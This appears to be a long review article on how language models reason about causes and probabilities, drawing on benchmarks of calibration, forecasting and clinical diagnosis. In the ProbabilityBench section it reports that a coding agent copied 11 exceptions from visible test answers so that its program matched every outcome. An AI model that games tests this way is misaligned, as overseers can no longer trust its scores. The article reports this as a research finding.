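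Limited memory also hurts some models' performance. In ACED, an agent normally sees only the latest result and its own notes, although it can reopen the stored data with code. Showing the full history instead raised Astra's acceptance rate from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8 27B's from 4% to 19%. Opus's rate of working fixes rose from 39% to 52%, but its acceptance rate barely changed because its explanations remained poor. The full history made no clear difference to GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Haiku 5.5. Results also vary by chance, with three identical runs of Sol producing acceptance rates of 43%, 22% and 31%.

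Statistical skill is the hardest to isolate. The best evidence comes from CausaLab, where Yang, Zhang and colleagues kept the same graphs but replaced straight-line relations with curved ones. GPT-5 mini still found plausible causes, but its accuracy fell from 48% to 24% because it got the numbers in the equation wrong. Scoring only the final answer would have made this look like a failure of causal reasoning.

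More reasoning did not reliably help, although it helps a lot on formal problems. In CausalGame, GPT-5.5 reached 66.8% survival at its standard reasoning setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest, differences well within normal variation. An agent that reasons longer can correct its calculations, but it still lacks the results of any experiments it didn't run.

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues warn that their milestones show which step an investigation reached, but not whether it failed because of causal reasoning, statistics or search. To tell these apart, researchers could give an agent the right levers and see whether it finds the dose, or give it the complete data and see whether it picks the right fix. The study did not test people on the repairs, so it is unknown whether 43% is low by human standards.

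## Judging likelihood when the facts leave the answer open

An agent that can't run any more experiments still has to estimate how likely each explanation is. A chatbot is in this position from the start when someone asks whether a new drug caused a rash. The person describes the causes they thought of, and the model also has to estimate how likely it is that the cause is one they didn't mention.

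### Two readings of the same collider

Suppose again that rain and the sprinkler each occur on half of all nights, independently. A closed-world judge treats this description as complete and assumes that either cause always wets the grass and nothing else ever does (m = 1, b = 0). An open-world judge assumes that each cause wets the grass only half the time it occurs (m = 0.5), because a shower can be too light or a nozzle can jam. This judge also assumes that dew or something else wets the grass on 30% of nights (b = 0.3). Both judges apply the leaky noisy-OR correctly.

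| Probability | Closed-world judge | Open-world judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wet grass after neither cause | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wet grass after one cause | 1 | 0.65 |
| Wet grass after both causes | 1 | 0.825 |
| Rain, if the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off | 1 | 0.68 |
| Rain, if the grass is wet and the sprinkler ran | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Rain, if nobody has seen the grass, with the sprinkler on or off | 0.50 | 0.50 |

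The open-world judge gets 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.30) = 0.68 and 0.825 / (0.825 + 0.65) = 0.56. Its explaining away is therefore only 0.125 (before rounding), compared with 0.5 for the closed-world judge, although both judges follow probability theory exactly.

That is close to the students' score of about 0.1, but their rule fidelity was well above this judge's 0.2 (0.5 − 0.3), so a different assumption accounts for only part of their weak explaining away. It accounts for none of their Markov violations, because the last row of the table is the same for both judges.

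Most of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested answered more like the closed-world judge, though the prompts did not say which reading to use. The closed-world reading is the usual convention in textbook exercises, where students are not expected to bring up dew. But the collider stories were about economies, societies and the weather, where other causes certainly exist, and answering 100 implies that none of them ever matters.

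Someone who can't tell which reading is meant can average over both. Suppose the two are equally plausible and the sprinkler was off. Under the closed-world reading, the chance of rain and wet grass is 0.5, and the chance of wet grass without rain is 0. Under the open-world reading, the chances are 0.325 and 0.15. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is therefore (0.5 + 0.325) / (0.5 + 0.325 + 0.15), or 0.85. Only someone who has ruled out the open-world reading should be certain that it rained. A closed-world answer to an ambiguous question is best seen as an unstated assumption, but it becomes an error if the model keeps giving it after someone mentions the dew.

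### Alternative causes and disabling conditions

In 1989, the psychologist Ruth Byrne tested how people reason when they are told about a disabling condition, which stops a cause from having its usual effect. All her participants read this sentence about a student: "If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library." Some also read about another reason for going, such as having a textbook to read. Others read that the library had to stay open, which makes a closed library the disabling condition.

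The two additions affected different inferences. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) reports that when participants knew the textbook was another possible reason for studying late, only 13% concluded from her studying late that she had an essay, but 96% still concluded from the essay that she would study late. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports that only 38% concluded from the essay that she would study late when they had read about opening hours. In the noisy-OR, the textbook raises the background leak and the opening hours lower the strength of the cause.

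The participants who stopped predicting a late night in the library were wrong by the rules of logic, because the first sentence says she will go if she has an essay. Their answer is still sensible as a judgment about a real student. The experiment also shows that people's reading of the sentence can change, since they leave more room for other factors once someone reminds them that such factors exist.

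The same comparison would work well for language models. The lawn question could be asked in two versions, one in which nothing else wets the grass and one in which dew does so on 30% of mornings. If a model's answer moves from 1 towards 0.68 in the second version, it had been assuming that nothing else wets the grass, and if the answer stays at 1, the model was following a rule it can't adjust.

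A related test suggests that models' caution depends heavily on the kind of request. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) presented four models with the same statistical relationships, either as an academic question or as a request for practical advice. In the academic version, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always withheld a causal judgment and named a specific reason why the data could not support one. When asked for advice, Claude did so in 18% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92% to 7%. An adviser sometimes has to recommend something before the evidence is complete, but can still warn the user about what is uncertain. Most of these answers contained no substantive warning, although the models could evidently think of unmentioned causes.

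### Likelihoods of everyday events

The lawn example has exact probabilities because someone invented them, but for most everyday questions about cause and effect, nobody knows the probabilities. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied such questions with a set of 210 called ProbCOPA. They took 105 items from the older COPA test, each with one situation and two possible effects, and asked about each effect separately. For example, given that a drought occurred in the region, one question is how likely it is that the crops perished, and another is how likely it is that the water became contaminated.

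Between 25 and 30 people rated each item on a slider from 0 to 100, with a guide that translated ranges into words such as "somewhat likely". The average ratings were very stable. When new participants rated 30 of the items, their averages correlated with the original ones at 0.98.

The researchers then asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the same ratings, 30 times per item. The models' ratings agreed with people's for effects that people found very likely or very unlikely, but differed for the effects in between, because the models rarely gave a rating near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 avoided the middle least. The different wording of the models' prompt does not explain the gap, since another group of people saw wording closer to it and gave much the same ratings as the first group.

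The models' ratings also varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person, and for Gemini 3 this was true of every item. Raising the temperature did not help, because some models began producing endless random text before they became as varied as people. Asking the model to answer as a 23-year-old barista or a 58-year-old factory worker had little effect. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested separately, usually gave the same number all 30 times and apparently did no written reasoning first.

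Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples of the models' written reasoning and found that 90 discussed alternative outcomes. For example, when asked whether someone with a flat bicycle tire pumped air into it, Kimi K2 listed replacing the tire and taking the bike to a shop as other possibilities. So the models usually listed alternatives but gave them less weight than people did. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not significantly change the median rating on any of the 30 items the researchers checked.

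### Agreement, spread and calibration

The models may not be overconfident, although Kamath and colleagues connect their results with earlier findings of overconfidence. A model's ratings can match people's on average, vary as much as people's do, or match how often the events really happen, and doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose that traffic gets worse after 70% of accidents on some highway, while people's estimates average 60% and range from 30% to 90%. A model that always answered 70% would match the real frequency but not the average or spread of people's estimates.

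| A model's ratings over 30 runs | Agrees with people on average | Varies as people do | Matches the real frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 every time | Yes | No | No |
| 30 to 90, averaging 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70 every time | No | No | Yes |

ProbCOPA measures agreement and spread. It can't measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, because nobody knows how often droughts of this unspecified kind destroy crops. Kamath and colleagues say that such inferences have no fixed answers against which to score accuracy. The results therefore can't show whether the models' estimates are too extreme or people's are too cautious.

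Low variation is even weaker evidence of overconfidence. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will put the chance of heads at 50% every time. Thirty runs of one model are also more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people. Pooling the ratings of all eight models gives a fairer comparison, and the pooled ratings were closer to the human pattern but still didn't match it. Matching human variation matters for simulating a survey, but a patient who wants to know the chance of a side effect needs calibrated estimates.

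Researchers need outcomes to measure calibration. Suppose that in the open-world judge's version of the lawn, it rained before 68 of 100 mornings with wet grass and no sprinkler. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of rain and y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Answer given every morning | Gap between answer and frequency | Brier score |
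|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.68 | 0 | 0.22 |

In the lawn example, the closed-world judge answers with certainty and scores worse than it would by saying "50%" every morning. Even the best possible answer scores 0.22, because the outcome is inherently uncertain.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can give the wrong probability every time. Overall, it had rained before 61% of mornings with wet grass, so someone who ignores the sprinkler and always says 0.61 is perfectly calibrated. But the right answer is either 0.68 or 0.56, depending on whether the sprinkler ran. The Brier score penalises this error, while calibration measures do not. The usual calibration measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups such as 0–10% and 10–20%, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps,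 giving larger groups more weight.

### Estimating facts about the world

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 178 questions that have real answers but are unlikely to appear in training text. The questions come from large data sets on American health, job salaries and company funding, filtered by up to three randomly chosen conditions. A typical question asks for the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some level. The model has to give a probability distribution for the answer, such as a bell curve with a mean and a width.

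The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to whole distributions. For every possible value x, it compares the model's probability that the true answer is below x with the truth, which is 1 if the answer is below x and 0 if not. The score adds up the squared differences over all values of x. The table divides each model's score by that of a simple statistical estimate from five randomly chosen people, jobs or companies. A figure below 1 means the model did better than that estimate.

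| Model | Health | Company funding | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 1.01 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 0.99 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.65 | 1.04 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.76 | 1.13 | 4.56 |

The models' knowledge was thus worth about five cases at best. Still, combining o4-mini's estimate with five real cases gave a better estimate than those cases alone about 70% of the time in each subject.

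The stated uncertainty was less reliable. All the models tended to overestimate. Their ranges were too narrow for company funding, where even the best models needed about three standard deviations on either side of their estimate to capture 80% of the true values. A well-calibrated bell curve would need about 1.3. For salaries, the ranges tended to be too wide. A model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on the health questions, but not a reliable one on the others. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Anyone with the data could look up the answers, so the test measures how well models judge their own ignorance, not how they handle uncertainty that looking things up can't remove.

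### Cases with exact probabilities

For intrinsic uncertainty, the ideal test would supply the true probability of the outcome in each case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating the cases. A program generates all the facts that determine an outcome, then writes a short memo that reveals only some of them. To get the exact probability, it adds up the probabilities of all the hidden situations that fit the memo and calculates what share of that total leads to the outcome. The memos describe papers under peer review, companies that might default on their debts, and AI agents that might be leaking a secret.

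The leak cases have the structure of the lawn. An agent may or may not have hidden a secret letter at a certain position in a file name, with equal probability. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of k letters. If the agent hid it, the letter at that position is certain to be one of the k. Otherwise, it is one of them by chance with probability k/26. When the letter matches, the probability of a leak is therefore

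P(leak | match) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × k/26) = 26 / (26 + k),

which is 0.87 for k = 4. Accidental matches play the part of the background leak, and a closed-world judge would ignore them and answer 1. The models have an extra difficulty, because the memos do not say which position matters. They have to work it out from solved examples.

Knowing the true probability p, the researchers could score a model's answer q directly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

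KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The score is 0 when q equals p, and false certainty makes it much worse. If rain has probability 0.68, answering 1 gives an infinite score. To avoid this, the researchers treat an answer of 1 as 0.999, which lowers the score to about 1.56. The opposite mistake, answering 0.68 when rain is certain, gives a score of only 0.38.

The comparison covered 16 models, each given 25 solved examples per case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average score on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best on leaks and defaults. Half of the models were "decision models", a recent type that returns a probability without writing an answer. These usually offered the best accuracy for their price.

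More examples did not always improve the answers. On peer review, the decision model Jev's score improved from 0.248 to 0.203 as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna's worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. In the simulation, 24.1% of papers are accepted, and the published figures imply that answering "24.1%" every time would score about 0.36. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than someone who knew only the acceptance rate and had not read the memos. Answering "24.1%" every time would also be perfectly calibrated, which is why Dai, Tang and colleagues score each case separately.

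### Simulated futures and real ones

In the newest study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026), Lee, Merrill and colleagues paused simulated worlds, such as a city-building game, described the situation to 24 models and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. If a disaster happened in 15 replays, its true probability was about 1.5%.

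Every model overestimated rare events in the city. On 940 questions about events whose true probability was at most 5% and averaged 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Some overestimation is unavoidable because the models saw only a report, not the full state of the game. Anyone with incomplete information will guess too high, on average, on questions chosen because their true probability is low. But that can hardly explain an average forecast of 30%.

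This is the opposite of the ProbCOPA result, where models avoided middling answers. The two results are compatible because a model can be too sure that a familiar consequence will follow and still give too much weight to a disaster mentioned in the question. Together, they rule out a simple correction such as moving all of a model's probabilities towards 50%.

Lee and colleagues also tested how models revise a forecast. In a strategy game, the models first gave the probability of an event, then learned one true fact about what happened later and answered again. When the fact made a noticeable difference, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, so the new forecasts were, on average, no better than the old ones. People make a similar error with colliders, explaining away in the right direction but by the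 wrong amount.

In a simulated epidemic, the models had to predict infections after an intervention, a vaccination campaign. All 23 models compared beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, however, only 7 of 24 beat a textbook set of epidemic equations that used only the information in the report the models were given. That information supported a better answer than the other 17 gave, so their error was not intrinsic to the problem. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings where they could, so more reasoning might close some of the gap.

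Models do better on real events, especially when they can search for information. According to a July 2026 report that Lee and colleagues cite, models likely forecast as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records, on a set of real-world questions. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026, and let them search only material published before that date. On 54 questions that people had also bet on, the best three models did slightly better than the betting market with search, but every model did worse than the market without it.

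GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of roughly 0.05 by chance. Astra is therefore about as well calibrated as this test can show, while Opus's error is moderate but larger than chance alone would explain. Either model would suit a user who only wants to know which outcome is more likely, but Astra would be better for someone who has to weigh a 10% risk against its consequences.

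### Why training may favour confident answers

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which older models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Verbal estimates can also mislead, because models attach higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found. A reader may therefore take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model would assign.

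*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false confidence to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't memorised. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

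This stage explains errors, but not why models sound sure of them. Predicting text rewards good calibration, because the average penalty per word is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that the probabilities models assign to text are therefore fairly well calibrated at this point. The confidence a model states in its answers is a different quantity, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

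The second stage turns the text predictor into an assistant, and developers judge their progress largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If the tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalize wrong answers in this way, because a few extra tests for honesty would not outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

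Causal problems with yes-or-no answers create the same incentive. A model that answers "yes" gets full marks whether the probability is 51% or 99%, so the scoring doesn't reward it for telling the two apart. Kamath and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, where an answer is either right or wrong. That could be why the models avoid the middle of the probability scale, although nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without such problems.

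Scoring against single outcomes can also reward copying the answers. In another part of ProbabilityBench, a coding agent wrote programs to classify the memos and could see the test answers. In one program for the leak cases, it wrote the correct rule and then added 11 exceptions copied from the answers. The program matched every recorded outcome, which takes luck or access to the answers when uncertainty is intrinsic. Measured against the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 98.2% for the best possible rule.

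### Training for calibrated uncertainty

Developers can also reward a model for stating the right amount of doubt. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled several answers to each trivia question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used questions with known answers to convert this measure into a probability that the model was wrong. Then they trained the model itself to reason about its answer and state that probability.

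| Calibration error (%) | Trivia questions | Arithmetic problems, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0 | 32.2 |
| Before training, with step-by-step reasoning | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| Trained with a reward based on the Brier score | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| Trained on disagreement between answers | 7.2 | 3.2 |

The reward based on the Brier score helped only on the kind of question used in training. It may have taught the model how often it is right about trivia, which is a poor guide to how often it is right about arithmetic. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) also derives its training target from repeated answers, and it too reports lower calibration error and less overconfidence.

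Both methods teach a model to estimate whether its own answer is correct. This works when there is a correct answer and the model sometimes misses it. It is less suited to questions like those in ProbCOPA, where the answer is itself a likelihood. If a model gives the same extreme rating 30 times in a row, there is no disagreement among its answers to learn from.

Training on real events avoids this difficulty, because the outcomes show whether the stated probabilities were right. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of every larger model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. When the model was also given the current market price, the error fell from 0.099 to 0.065.

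## Deciding where a model's causal judgments can be trusted

Even with a well-calibrated probability, the right decision still depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be and whether someone else can check the case first. Medicine is a useful example because doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know the cause of an illness, and researchers have now tested many language models on clinical cases.

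### A treatment decision with an unmentioned cause

Suppose a patient has a fever, and the notes list two possible causes, an infection and a reaction to a medicine. A test has ruled out the reaction. The drug for the infection has harsh side effects, so giving it to someone without the infection adds four days of illness, while withholding it from someone with the infection adds one. If the probability of infection is p, treating adds 4(1 − p) days on average and not treating adds p days, so treating is better only if p is above 0.8.

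Suppose the probabilities are those of the open-world judge in the previous section, where an unmentioned cause produces a fever in 30% of patients. The probability of infection is then 0.684. The expected loss is 1.26 days with treatment and 0.68 days without it, so the doctor should not treat. But a model with a closed-world reading reports a probability of 1, because the only other cause in the notes is absent, and recommends the drug.

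Another option is to abstain and send the case to a specialist, who will always get it right, but the delay loses 0.3 days. Review has the smallest expected loss when p and 4(1 − p) are both above 0.3, that is, when p is between 0.3 and 0.925.

| Reported probability | Choice without review | Average cost (days) | Choice with review | Average cost (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.684 | Don't treat | 0.68 | Refer | 0.30 |
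| 1 | Treat | 1.26 | Treat | 1.26 |

Access to the specialist cuts the cost by more than half if the model reports the right probability, but saves nothing if it reports 1, because the model then never defers to the specialist. An abstention rule that relies on the model's reported probability can't correct an error in that probability.

The closed-world model could still be good enough in a hospital where unmentioned causes are rare. Suppose the figure of 0.684 applies to 10% of these patients, and the other 90% certainly have the infection. Treating everyone then loses 0.13 days on average, which is less than a review loses. In a second hospital, where the figure applies to half the patients, treating everyone loses 0.63 days, about twice as much as a review. The two policies lose the same amount of time when the share is about 24%. The model's output is 1 for every patient in both hospitals,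 so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### How models revise a diagnosis

Doctors learn about a case bit by bit and have to revise their diagnosis as they go. Medical schools test this skill with script concordance questions, which give a short case and a possible diagnosis, then add a new fact. The student rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and the score depends on how a panel of experts answered.

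In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025), McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models and compared their answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The better models matched or beat the students on several question sets, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

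The models chose extreme ratings too often and seldom rated a fact as changing nothing. McCoy said in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* that about 30% of the questions added an irrelevant fact, which the models treated as significant about 90% of the time. The format may encourage this, since asking how a fact changes a diagnosis suggests that it does. But doctors saw the same format and ignored such facts more often.

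The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* covered only four models, and the one that reasoned before answering, o1-preview, scored about five points lower than GPT-4o. Training models to reason step by step may not be the cause, since o3 also reasons before answering and had the highest score in the published version.

Newer models still have trouble with real cases. For *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote similar questions about 194 patients from a large hospital's emergency department. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.2's top diagnosis matched that of the physicians' consensus in 69.6% of cases when it answered without reasoning and 70.1% when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped the same model far more on CLadder's formal problems, probably because those problems include the graph and the probabilities, which a patient's notes do not.

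Physicians often disagreed about these cases too. Two of them gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their rankings of the possible diagnoses at the end of a case had a correlation of 0.77, while the models' correlations with the consensus ranged from 0.44 to 0.63. Like the script concordance study, this one measures agreement with experts, not whether they or the models were right about the patient.

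Other clinical results are more favourable. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which an OpenAI model did at least as well as several hundred physicians on written triage cases and on reasoning under uncertainty. It also describes a test of 21 models on 29 cases, in which the models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early stages, where they tended to settle on one explanation too soon. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that reported these results, says most models became more accurate when they also had laboratory results and images. Consulting a model is therefore riskiest at the early stage, when many causes are still possible.

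### Missing information and stated confidence

Two small studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a model's confidence shows when it lacks information.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The paper's abstract says accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but the results show almost no change. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, stayed between 82.0% and 83.6%. The models' confidence hardly changed either, which the researchers consider a failure. However, the questions still contained all their original facts, so ignoring the warnings was reasonable.

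The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 86.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8 | 87.1 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 69.1 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 99.8 | 76.0 |

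The fifth model, Llama 3 8B, abstained least often, but its other figures are inconsistent, because the paper reports a higher rate of confident errors (82.8%) than of all errors (79.8%).

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence was more useful for spotting errors. When the right answer was removed, GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points and GPT-4o's by 5. A doctor who ignored every answer with a confidence of 80% or less would have avoided about three quarters of GPT-5's errors, but about a third of GPT-4o's. A model's abstention rate is therefore not enough to judge how safe it is.

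This test also leaves in all of the patient's symptoms, which may point clearly to a diagnosis that is no longer on the list. "Insufficient information" is then not quite true, so a model might choose the closest remaining option instead. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a fairer version. Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct answers to 100 questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 where a clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice.

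*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) used 45 invented cases that pointed to Alzheimer's disease, to depression or to neither clearly, each presented in three formats. The study left out actual clinical facts, such as test results or a relative's account of the patient's decline. On the cases with a correct answer, the small model GPT-4.1 nano was right 93.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 78.4%. Its confidence was lower when information was missing, and it output a request for more information in all 27 trials where the evidence was evenly balanced.

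Its confidence was also higher when it was right. This is commonly measured as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. GPT-4.1 nano scored about 0.87 and GPT-5 scored 0.92.

These results are encouraging, but they come from very little data. GPT-4.1 nano made only seven errors, five of them on a single type of case, in which moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease came with some signs of depression. It got four of the nine trials of that type right (44%), with an average confidence of 73%, but those trials were based on only three cases. Missing facts lowered its confidence by about five points, while conflicting facts had no clear effect.

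Both studies could be right, because a model may detect that its evidence is weak when choosing between two diagnoses but still not allow for both being wrong. Nazzal's study requires only the ability to detect weak evidence, since one of the two options is always correct. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models allow for both options being wrong, which the closed-world model in the fever example cannot do.

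Too little confidence can also cause mistakes. In Nazzal's study, GPT-5.5 was right on every case that had a correct answer, but its average confidence was only 78.6%. A doctor who took its numbers literally and treated only when the probability was above 80% would probably withhold treatment from some patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly.

### Which tasks are safer

Models are easier to rely on when the question states every relevant cause. An engineer who asks which of three valves could have caused a leak may know that the system has no others, so the model is right to consider only those three. A doctor almost never knows that the listed causes of a symptom are the only possible ones. The user can sometimes correct for unlisted causes by telling the model how often they produce the effect, but only if the user knows or can estimate that figure.

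Feedback also helps, because it shows how often the model's answers are right, but only if the outcome reveals the cause. A patient whose fever goes away after taking the drug may not have had the infection, since many fevers pass without treatment. A hospital that treats everyone the model recommends and counts recoveries could conclude that the model is excellent even if half of those patients never needed the drug. A later laboratory test for the infection would be much better feedback.

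A mistake does less harm if it can be undone. If the drug had mild side effects and a needless course meant losing only one day, treatment would be the better choice above a probability of 0.5. The true probability of 0.684 and the model's answer of 1 would then lead to the same decision, so the model's error would do no harm. The same model can therefore be suitable for suggesting a cheap test but not for recommending surgery. Reversible decisions also give people time to learn from feedback, as an agent can when it adjusts one control in a greenhouse and watches the yield.

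None of this helps much if the model has been tested only on tidy questions. Real clinical notes contain abbreviations, irrelevant findings and gaps. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicts accuracy on real cases, and that the ranking of models can reverse between the two. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on the hospital's own notes, including reworded and incomplete versions.

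### Tests before use

Each of the three hypotheses suggests different tests.

| If the model relies on | The main danger is | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Normative causal computation | A correct calculation from a wrong assumption | Present the same case with other causes unmentioned, ruled out, or common, and check that the probability changes by the right amount |
| A human-like shortcut | Mistakes that a human reviewer also makes | Ask whether one independent cause makes another more likely, and compare the model's errors with those of the people who will review it |
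| Brittle pattern matching | Answers that depend on the wording or on familiar cases | Reword and reorder the case, add irrelevant findings, remove necessary ones, and include cases from after the model's training |

A model may use more than one of these processes, so a serious evaluation needs all three kinds of test. It should also use the same settings people will use in practice, because a model that passes when it can write out long reasoning may fail when it has to answer immediately.

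The most useful result to report is how many decisions change. In the fever example with a specialist available, a rewording that moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.99 doesn't change the decision, because the doctor treats the patient either way. A rewording that moves it from 0.91 to 0.94 crosses the threshold of 0.925, so the doctor treats the patient instead of referring them. Averaging the changes in probability would give more weight to the first rewording, even though only the second changes the decision.

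The first test in the table is the easiest to run and the most relevant to the example. It works like the two versions of the lawn question in the previous section. If the model's answer stays at 1 when other causes are common, no threshold will make its numbers safe to use for this decision. If the answer falls to about 0.68, a standard prompt that mentions other causes could be enough.

### Doctors and models together

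Dettki and colleagues suggest that models could complement people where human biases are unwelcome. Their collider results support this for explaining away, which people tend to do too weakly. For example, when a doctor has found one explanation for a symptom, a model could help the doctor lower the probability of the other. But a model that doesn't account for unmentioned causes may lower it too much. The study did not test people and models working together.

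A second opinion helps less when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor is wrong in 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 2% of cases. If the doctor is wrong in 60% of the cases the model gets wrong, both are wrong in 6%, so a review misses three times as many of the model's errors. Earlier sections described errors that people and models share, including errors about everyday scenarios, believable but invalid arguments, and causes that only work together. A reviewer who shares the model's mistake is likely to approve it. The studies of diagnosis described here don't report how much doctors' and models' mistakes overlap, but a hospital could measure this by having its doctors answer a set of cases before they see the model's answers.

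Asking the same model several times is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a medical question-answering system produce eight answers to each question. If each answer had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong about once in 15,000 questions. In the main experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 exam questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On harder, expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

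The researchers also gave the system evidence against its unanimous answers. It changed wrong answers more often (14.0% to 26.5% of the time) than right ones (3.3% to 5.5%), but it kept most of the wrong ones. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues describe a study of five difficult clinical scenarios in which more than half of the safety-critical requirements written by clinicians were not met by any model.

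Trials with doctors also show that people don't always catch a model's mistakes, even ones they could have avoided alone. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial in which incorrect suggestions from a model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had received training about AI and were free to ignore the suggestions. This figure measures the harm from bad advice, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better or worse overall with a model that is usually right. In a 2024 trial that Mehandru and colleagues cite, doctors with access to GPT-4 did no better at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 is now old, so trials of newer models could have a different result.

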